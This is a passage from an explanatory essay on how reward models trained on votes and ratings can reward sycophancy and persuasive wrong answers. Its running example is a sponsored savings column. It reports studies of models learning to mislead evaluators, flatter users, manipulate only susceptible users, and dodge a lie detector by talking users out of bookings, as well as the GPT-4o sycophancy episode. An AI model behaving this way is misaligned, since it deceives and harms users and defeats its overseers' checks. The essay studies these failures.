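This preparation made the models more accurate at later tasks, such as judging summaries, especially when the models were large and the later dataset was small. With 500 pairs for the later task, models did about 5 percentage points better if they had first learned to separate good answers from bad ones instead of learning the forum's exact ranking. Askell and colleagues suspected that models trained on rankings had to unlearn them, because other judges ranked things differently.

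Around the same time, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Early comments tend to score higher because more people see them, so the dataset includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. Suppose the honest savings answer appears at 9:00 and scores 40, and the imitation appears at 11:00 and scores 90. The dataset would include the pair and label the imitation "preferred". If the imitation had appeared first, the dataset would leave the pair out, because the head start might explain its lead.

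This rule deals with head starts, but the later comment may have had other unfair advantages, such as a lucky first vote or a well-known author. According to the dataset's description, visible scores influence voters, and the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still uses data from four of the forums.

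Forums also differ in their values. *ComPO* (2024) points out that the same two comments would get very different votes on r/askliberal and r/Conservative. If a developer pools votes from such forums without labelling each pair with its forum, the model can learn only a blend of their preferences, weighted towards the forum that supplied more pairs.

### Fifteen million pairs

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba and Fudan University, is the largest of these efforts. The researchers first trained a separate model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites and tested each model on RewardBench, a standard set of better and worse answers. The Stack Exchange model picked the better answer 84.4% of the time, the Reddit model 77.0% and the Quora model 69.0%. Training only on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics forum gave 83.3%, so the model applied much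 of what it learned to other subjects.

They then trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. The effect of more training depended on the test.

| Type of test | What the model had to do | Effect of more training |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject answers that had planted errors, were off-topic or were incomplete | Improvement at every model size |
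| Objective | Pick correct answers in coding, mathematics, science and similar tasks | Improvement on all six tests for the largest model, on some for the 7-billion-parameter one and on none for the smallest |
| Subjective | Agree with the choices of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | Little or no improvement, and sometimes a decline |

The adversarial results are encouraging because the savings column, like the adversarial examples, is well written but incomplete. A model trained on votes can even be more accurate than an individual voter. In one example, a chatbot user chose a false proof about divisibility over an answer with a valid counterexample. The reward model gave the false proof a score of −1.84 and the correct answer 0.76. Under the preference formula, this gap of 2.6 corresponds to a 93% chance that people would prefer the correct answer.

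The subjective tests are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues suspect that style was part of the problem. Early in training, the model correctly predicted voters' preferences in 82% of pairs where they had chosen the longer answer, but only 57% where they had chosen the shorter one. With more data, it got better at the second kind, and its rewards depended less on length. Its preferences therefore diverged from those of chatbot users and GPT-4, who still favoured longer answers. When the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests, but more training data still didn't help. None of the tests measured whose interests an answer served.

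Wang and colleagues also checked whether pairs with close vote counts were too unreliable to use. They trained separate models on pairs that were 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 or at least 11 votes apart, and found no consistent difference. The closest pairs gave the worst result on RewardBench, 79.9% against 84% to 86% for the other groups, but the best result on another benchmark.

The Stanford researchers, by contrast, suggest using pairs in which one comment has at least twice the other's score. The two findings may be compatible, since a comment that scores 4 against another's 2 has twice the score but leads by only two votes. The Stanford researchers also tested their models on further Reddit votes, while Wang and colleagues used other benchmarks. If close votes are as useful as lopsided ones, a model could learn something from the votes of a few readers who notice the 3.1% rate. But a two-vote lead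 that comes from the author's friends would get the same label.

Wang and colleagues also tried removing pairs in which an existing reward model disagreed with the voters. This helped only modestly with Stack Exchange data, and they argue that such disagreements reflect real human preferences, not noise. But a model trained only on the pairs with the strongest disagreement picked the correct answer in just 35% of objective comparisons. The selection method partly explains this low score, because the reward model used to select the pairs was good at the same kind of test. Even so, a vote can express a real preference for a wrong answer.

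### Lists, length and jargon

An earlier study, *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (Rosset, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), found that a small model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes learned very little about AI-written answers. Human judges compared how GPT-4, ChatGPT and another chatbot, all now long out of date, answered difficult research questions. The model agreed with the judges only 38.3% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss, so its errors were not just random.

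Rosset and colleagues blamed noisy votes, the different style of AI writing and the lack of truly irrelevant answers on the forum. They added pairs built to teach specific principles. In some, an AI answer based on search results ranked above one written without them, and in others a true answer ranked above a version with false claims. With all the additions, agreement rose to 66.8%. The larger models in *WorldPM* might have done better from votes alone, but Wang and colleagues didn't run this test.

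A reward model can also exaggerate a mild preference in its training data. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, all trained on a mixture of preference datasets rather than forum votes. In a sample of the training data, annotators chose an answer formatted as a list over one that wasn't 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon over one without it 54.4% of the time.

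The researchers then had an AI rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible. The reward models scored the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time and the longer version higher 60.1% of the time. People mostly liked the structured versions too. But on jargon, the reward models' ratings conflicted with the majority of human judges more than half the time.

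The preference formula suggests one reason for such exaggeration. If lists win 65.5% of comparisons and nothing else distinguishes the answers, the reward gap is ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. People would still choose the plain answer about a third of the time, but anyone who always picks the higher-reward answer will pick the list every time.

Style can therefore outweigh the penalty for a poor recommendation. In the savings example, the 3% of readers who noticed the poor recommendation gave the honest answer a lead of 0.41. If list formatting adds 0.64 to an answer's score and the effects add up, an imitation formatted as a list would beat an honest answer in plain prose by 0.23.

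Stylistic biases have persisted in newer models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art reward models are biased and that some favour the phrasing of particular AI models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists overconfidence, agreement with the user and answer order among the remaining biases. It also suggests that correcting for length is most likely to affect flattery and expressed confidence, so fixing one bias could make another worse.

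Some of a reward model's values may come from the language model it is built on rather than from voters. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that reward models inherit values this way, such as how much weight to give personal achievement relative to relationships with others.

### Forum voters, chatbot users and paid annotators

How much a reward model can learn about values also depends on who supplied the ratings and what they could see. Forum voters, chatbot users who click a thumb under an answer, and paid annotators all provide what is often called "human feedback", but they rate under very different conditions.

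| Who rates | Herding | Source effects | Limits of perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum voters who see scores | Yes, on some sites | Yes, from names and reputations | Yes |
| Chatbot users who click a thumb alone | No | Possible, from the chatbot's name or persona | Yes, usually with no second answer for comparison |
| Paid annotators who compare answers in private | No | No, unless the text itself suggests a source | Yes |

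A Stack Exchange page shows voters an answer's score, its position and its author's reputation. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) used the sites' records to estimate how much each affects votes. They looked for factors that changed one of these, such as the author's reputation, but had no direct effect on votes for the answer. By their estimates, ordinary regression had understated the effect of an author's gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 and overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of about 2. This fits the Stack Overflow experiment in which planted upvotes brought no extra votes. Stack Exchange votes may therefore be influenced less by earlier votes, and more by the author's reputation, than people assume.

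Chatbot users don't see how others rated an answer, so those ratings can't influence their own. But they know which company's chatbot they are using, and they may trust it. They also see one answer at a time, as the columnist's subscribers do, so a user who gets the 3.1% recommendation doesn't see 4.2% alongside it.

Arena, a website for comparing AI models, avoids some of these problems. Its users see two anonymous answers and learn the models' names only after voting (*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, 2026). *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) finds that Arena users mostly reward clarity, thoroughness, accuracy and conciseness. Anyone who doesn't know about the missing account could rate the savings column highly on all four.

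Paid annotators who compare unlabelled answers in private should be free of herding and mostly free of source effects, though an answer that opens with "As a financial adviser" brings its own source cue. They are still limited by how much they can notice in the time they have. In 2021, Askell and colleagues had contractors compare conversations with AI models of different sizes. The contractors preferred a model with 52 billion parameters to one with 13 billion only 55% of the time. The researchers doubted that the two models were so close in ability, and blamed the contractors' limited training and their incentive to finish quickly.

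Annotators can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces many disagreements to personal taste, different assumptions about how much the user knows, and different views on when an AI should refuse a request.

For the savings column, private comparison is probably the best of these methods if the other answer mentions the better account. An annotator who sees 3.1% next to 4.2% needs no special knowledge to ask why. But developers often generate both answers with the same model. If that model is biased towards the sponsor's bank, both answers may recommend the 3.1% account, and the annotator can only judge them on other qualities, such as humour.

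### How a hidden name can affect the reward

Deleting authors' names before training doesn't remove all source effects, because the names have already influenced the votes that determine which answer is labeled "preferred". If trusted authors tend to write in a certain way, the reward model can learn to reward their style. Askell and colleagues left authors' aliases in their Reddit data, so their model could also have learned from the aliases directly.

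Suppose that a trusted name gives an otherwise equal answer a 60% chance of winning. In the training data, trusted authors wrote 80% of the answers with dry jokes and a standing warning about emergency savings, but only 10% of the plain answers. If the developer pairs the two kinds at random, the results look like this:

| Which answer has a trusted author | Share of pairs | Chance that the joking answer wins |
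|---|---|---|
| Only the joking one | 72% | 60% |
| Both or neither | 26% | 50% |
| Only the plain one | 2% | 40% |

Overall, the joking answer wins 57% of the time. A model given only the text will learn a reward gap of about 0.28 in favour of the jokes and the warning, even if readers don't care about either. An AI imitation with the same jokes gets the same bonus, even under a name nobody knows.

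Visible scores can have a similar effect. If short answers usually appear first, and early answers gain votes from their head start, a reward model may learn that short answers are better. The Stanford dataset's timing rule guards against this. A developer could similarly limit the effect of names by pairing only answers whose authors have similar reputations. The Stanford dataset excludes comments by moderators and by the person who asked the question, but it doesn't match authors by reputation.

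Errors unrelated to the text are less harmful. Suppose voters would prefer one kind of answer 80% of the time, but lucky early votes reverse the result in a random fifth of the pairs. The preferred kind then wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Its reward advantage shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but it still gets the higher reward. More data would help the model estimate that gap precisely, whereas in the example with the jokes it would only give a more precise estimate of a bonus that the jokes don't deserve.

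A reward model that takes only text as input can also fail to learn from correct votes. The saver who voted against the 3.1% account had looked up that day's rates. In another year, 3.1% might have been the best rate available, and savers would have voted for the same recommendation. Unless the training data include the date and the rates on offer, the model can't learn why the votes changed.

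## What happens when a model is trained to win ratings

A reward model that slightly overrates the savings column does limited harm while it only ranks finished answers. Readers who see the 3.1% answer ranked above the 4.2% answer can still choose the 4.2% answer. The harm can be much greater when a developer uses the reward model to train a chatbot, because training changes which answers the chatbot writes. A user then gets one answer and doesn't see the alternatives that training has made rare.

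### How training multiplies a small preference

Developers usually train a chatbot to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving too far from the model they started with. Let π₀(*y*) be the chance that the starting model gives answer *y* to a particular question, and π(*y*) the chance that the trained model does. Training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

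The first term is the average reward of the trained model's answers, and the second is the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the trained model's answers, and it is zero only if the two models behave identically. β sets the size of the penalty, so a small β allows the trained model to move further from π₀ to increase reward.

The best possible solution is

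$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is the sum of π₀(*y*)*e*^(*r*(*y*)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best solution, substitute it into the objective, which becomes β ln *Z* − β KL(π‖π*). The first part doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

For two answers *a* and *b*, *Z* cancels out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

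Suppose 60% of people prefer the imitation to the honest answer. As in the forum example, that gives a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds that the model produces the imitation rather than the honest answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

| β | Odds of the imitation multiplied by | Its share if it starts at 50% | Its share if it starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 1.5% |
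| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% | 97% |

If β = 1 and the model starts out equally likely to write either answer, it learns to write the two answers in the same proportions as people prefer them. As β gets smaller, the 40% who preferred the honest answer have less and less effect on what the model writes.

The same arithmetic can favour honesty. If 3% of forum readers notice the poor recommendation and their votes give the honest answer a 60% win rate, training multiplies the odds of the honest answer by 58. Formatting also matters less than it did on the forum, where an imitation written as a list could beat an honest answer in plain prose. In training, the model can also try writing the honest answer as a list, and this version gets the highest reward if lists earn honest answers and imitations the same bonus. Training then favours whichever recommendation,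 honest or sponsored, the reward model scores higher when everything else is equal. If nobody notices the commission, the reward model scores the two equally.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training through best-of-*N* sampling, which generates several answers and shows the user the one with the highest reward. Suppose one draft in ten recommends the sponsored account and the reward model always scores such drafts a little higher than the others. With 16 drafts, the user gets a sponsored recommendation 81% of the time, however small the difference in score.

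*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same formula and lists its idealised assumptions, which are that the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons and that training finds the exact optimum for each question separately. Real reward models learn from limited data, and a real chatbot uses one network for every question, so a change that helps with one answer can affect others. The figure of 58 is therefore the ideal endpoint of training, not a forecast. Actual training might stop well short of it or find odd answers that the reward model badly overrates.

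### When raters' bias makes a model more agreeable

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. It is the best-studied example of this multiplication, partly because researchers can state a false belief to a model and check whether it agrees.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief a share *p* of the time and corrects it otherwise. Let *m*₁ be the average of *e*^(*r*/β) over its agreeing answers and *m*₀ the average over its correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues show that ideal training changes the share of agreeing answers by

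$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Agreement therefore becomes more common if and only if *m*₁ is greater than *m*₀. The formula holds for any behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, such as recommending a sponsor's account.

When training is gentle, this condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards, which Shapira and colleagues trace back to the raters. Take every pair of an agreeing answer and a correcting one, and let *P* be the chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, gentle training increases agreement when

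$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P}{1-P}\right] > 0$$

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still fail this test. Suppose all correcting answers are equally good, and nine in ten agreeing answers are pleasant and beat the correcting answers 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but the average above is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09, so very gentle training would make the model slightly less agreeable.

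Stronger training would do the opposite. With β = 0.1, the fawning answers almost disappear, and the odds of each pleasant answer relative to a correction rise 58-fold. Raters who punish crude flattery can train a model to flatter more skilfully. The same could happen with imitations if readers reject the clumsy ones and slightly prefer the good ones.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. They wrote questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, then generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-*N* sampling made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts. These reward models therefore encouraged correction more often than agreement,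 but their error rate was still high.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected from paid raters. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, but no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

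In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguished warranted from unwarranted agreement. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points among users of Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Much of this preference was for answers that agreed with users who were right. But when users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

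Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this makes ratings favor sycophantic answers more, because a rater who believes the mistake in a question will like an answer that repeats it. They haven't tested the idea, and these datasets differ in too many other ways to show whether it is true. If they are right, a thumbs-up from a chatbot's user is a riskier training signal than a rating from someone who didn't ask the question.

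### How much of the blame belongs to ratings

Other recent work suggests that much sycophancy is present before any training on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of their training. Their three benchmarks measured whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, echoes users' opinions, or protects users' self-image when giving advice. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. After the earlier stage of training on example conversations, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training.

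This is consistent with the theory, which says that preference training can increase or reduce sycophancy depending on the reward, and it is a good reason not to assume that ratings caused whatever sycophancy a finished chatbot shows. However, the three models are small, and many of the conversations they learned from were written by larger models that had been through preference training. Some of the sycophancy in those conversations may therefore have come from ratings.

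Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly various training datasets activated the models' internal pattern for sycophancy. The Stanford dataset of Reddit votes activated it less than either the example conversations or the preference data. This preliminary check suggests that forum votes may encourage flattery less than other sources do. Forum voters mostly judge replies to someone else, so they have less reason to enjoy the flattery.

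Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that studies disagree about the origin of sycophancy because some measure whether a model defers to a claim in the question, while others measure whether it gives up its answer when a user objects. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Models that had only learned to predict text already deferred to claims in the question, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. These models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every version with later training gave up its answers more often than the model it came from.

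The first behaviour resembles the source heuristic, and these models did not learn it from raters. AI judges may therefore be biased towards famous names before any training on human votes.

### Wrong answers that win approval

Training on ratings can also change how easily people spot a fault. The best-known experiment on this, by Wen and colleagues in 2024, used small models that are now well out of date. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each argument, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run and test. They earned more for correct verdicts.

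The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments and once with one based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because their evaluators usually tried only a couple of simple tests.

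| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test an evaluator ran, including one that passed all four of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

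For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for correctness, using the answer key for reading and the full set of tests for programming. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' approval of wrong answers increased far less than it had after training on the human-style rewards. The reading model trained this way often gave unconvincing arguments, since its training had not rewarded persuasion.

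A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the reading results. They found that the code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward models never saw the stories. Training under these conditions can make a model's answers sound more convincing without making them more accurate.

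Chandna and colleagues reran the setting that used Arena votes, with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings. The code for the programming setting had also cut off about a third of the problems, a less serious fault.

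Wen's team defended the setup as realistic in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that many developers shorten long texts to save computing power, and that people in a hurry can't check every answer against a long document. Chandna and colleagues respond that Wen's team never mentioned these choices in their paper and presented the setup as ordinary practice.

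The critique seems right that the experiment is weak evidence about well-run training, but the flaw makes it a closer parallel to the savings column. Like a subscriber who has never seen the 4.2% account, a reward model that has never seen the story can't reward an answer for being right, but can still reward it for being persuasive. The rerun also suggests that supplying the missing text could help, since accuracy improved much more when both models had the full story than when the researchers reinstated the cuts.

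### Users who get different answers

A model usually has no information about a paid rater, who judges answers to someone else's question, but a chatbot's user reveals a good deal in conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model might learn from that difference. They trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other AI models. In one experiment, 2% of these users would reward answers that were bad for them. The model learned to recognise those users from what they revealed about themselves and gave them harmful answers, while still treating the other 98% properly.

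Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity missed the change because they rarely included anything resembling the susceptible users. The experiment shows that a model can learn this behaviour from ratings alone, but not how common it is, because the researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable and no real people took part. In their critique of Wen and colleagues, Carroll and co-authors accept that training on users' ratings can reward a model for misleading them. They mainly doubt that ordinary training on paid raters' judgments does so to the extent Wen and colleagues reported.

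An overall approval rate would be a poor way to judge a model like this. Suppose a publisher replaces the savings column with a personal AI adviser and rewards it for both approval and commissions. Its best strategy is to recommend the 4.2% account to the 14.6% of readers who would notice a worse one, and the 3.1% account to everyone else. If it could identify those readers perfectly, approval would stay at 90%, and the readers who could have exposed the problem would never see it. This is an extrapolation, but it removes the main reason to hope that a few attentive readers would protect the rest.

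Chatbots often have information about their users from earlier conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, messages written to invite unwarranted agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised such agreement in all 14, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a much older model. A profile of a different person made little difference. The profiles and messages were synthetic. The study also tested only finished models, so ratings may not have caused the increase.

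### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT went wrong in a similar but more visible way in 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes.

Before the launch, the model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in its A/B tests, which compared the ratings and behaviour of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch specifically measured sycophancy, and it had not asked the expert testers to look for it. OpenAI went ahead because the users who tried the model seemed to like it.

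The launch began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI believes that several changes together caused the problem, and that they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward. The episode is therefore good evidence that ratings can fail to stop a sycophantic model, but weaker evidence that they made the model sycophantic.

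Ratings may still help find such faults, even though the A/B tests measured almost exactly what a crowd rating measures and gave the wrong result. The judgments of a few experts who talked to the model at length were more accurate than its users' combined scores.

But users also helped to expose the problem. OpenAI says it spent the weekend watching early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and reversed the update within days. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so a fault that few people in a small trial objected to could quickly produce many complaints. OpenAI doesn't say whether thumbs-down ratings rose or whether it was written complaints that exposed the problem. If it was the complaints, this fits the pattern on Stack Overflow, where people often described a problem in a comment without voting against the post.

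The fault was also easy to see, because a user who shares a bad business idea and gets extravagant praise has all the evidence in the conversation. Readers of the savings column have no such evidence, so the public's quick reaction to open flattery is little reason to expect a quick reaction to a competent imitation.

### What developers can add to ratings

OpenAI's account describes a mixture of rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety, compliance with written principles and whether users like the answers, but it doesn't give their weights. As of May 2025, the company also used thumbs-up rates, side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use to help decide whether to launch a model, though its practice may have changed since. Each signal used alongside ratings can correct some of their errors, unless it lacks the same information.

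A developer can write down how a model should behave and have people or AI judges apply the rules. There is some evidence that even a simple instruction helps. When Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers before the conversations a reward model was scoring, it chose consistently less sycophantic answers. But a principle is only useful if it affects decisions. OpenAI's published rules already discouraged sycophancy when it launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

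The wording of a grading rule can also cause the problem the rule is meant to prevent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting users' factual errors. The researchers then trained a small model with rules that either promoted or suppressed each of 20 values. On average, it agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the rules promoted a value and 36.9% when they suppressed it. The researchers had picked those values because they expected them to cause problems, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. For the savings column, "recommend the best available account and disclose any commission" would be a much better rule than "be supportive of the reader", if the judge could look up the rates.

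**Expert review.** The GPT-4o testers are the best evidence for expert review, and OpenAI promised afterwards to let concerns like theirs block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to test directly for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some models earlier. Ordinary raters are less reliable on difficult subjects. Sharma and colleagues showed people a persuasive answer that endorsed a common misconception and another that corrected it. People usually preferred the correction, but less consistently as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. Expertise alone isn't enough, though. Wen and colleagues' programming evaluators were experienced and had time to run the code, but they still approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. An editor reviewing the savings column therefore needs a table of rates to check it against, as well as knowledge of banking.

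When a question has an answer that someone can verify, a developer can reward the model for getting it right. To estimate how much difference this could make, Sharma and colleagues had a sycophantic model write 4,096 replies to each of a set of misconceptions, then used different scorers to pick the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model for Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot, picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. A scorer that always chose a truthful reply when there was one still picked a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time, because none of the replies was truthful in those cases.

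Rewarding answers that a computer can check doesn't necessarily make a model less sycophantic on other questions. Yang and colleagues found the largest increase late in training in OLMo 3, whose tendency to echo users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% after a final stage that used such rewards. The same stage raised Tülu 3's score by only 1.5 points, so the large increase may be peculiar to OLMo 3. A computer can check the interest rate in a savings column, but not every judgment the column makes about what is good for a reader.

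A developer who can identify a particular fault can also penalise it directly. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement with false beliefs more common. With *m*₁ and *m*₀ as before, it is

$$\lambda = \beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

or zero if that is negative. If every imitation beats every honest answer 60% of the time, λ is 0.41, which exactly cancels the reward gap. This prevents an increase but leaves whatever the starting model already did. It also requires a reliable detector, and a model in training may learn to get around a poor one. In one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, an AI judge removed conversations in which the model had lied about completing a booking. The model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead. A publisher that had a reliable detector for hidden commissions wouldn't need readers' votes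 to find them.

People often rate advice before they know how it turned out. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither that statement nor its second one shows that the plan works. Williams and colleagues also point to short-sighted ratings as a cause of harmful training. They tried training over longer conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether this helped or hurt.

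Waiting to ask for ratings should help most when the result of bad advice becomes obvious. Someone who relies on a chatbot's false claim about a booking will discover the error at the airport. But a saver in the 3.1% account will see her balance grow every month, and she would probably still give the column a thumbs-up unless the developer showed her the 4.2% rate first.
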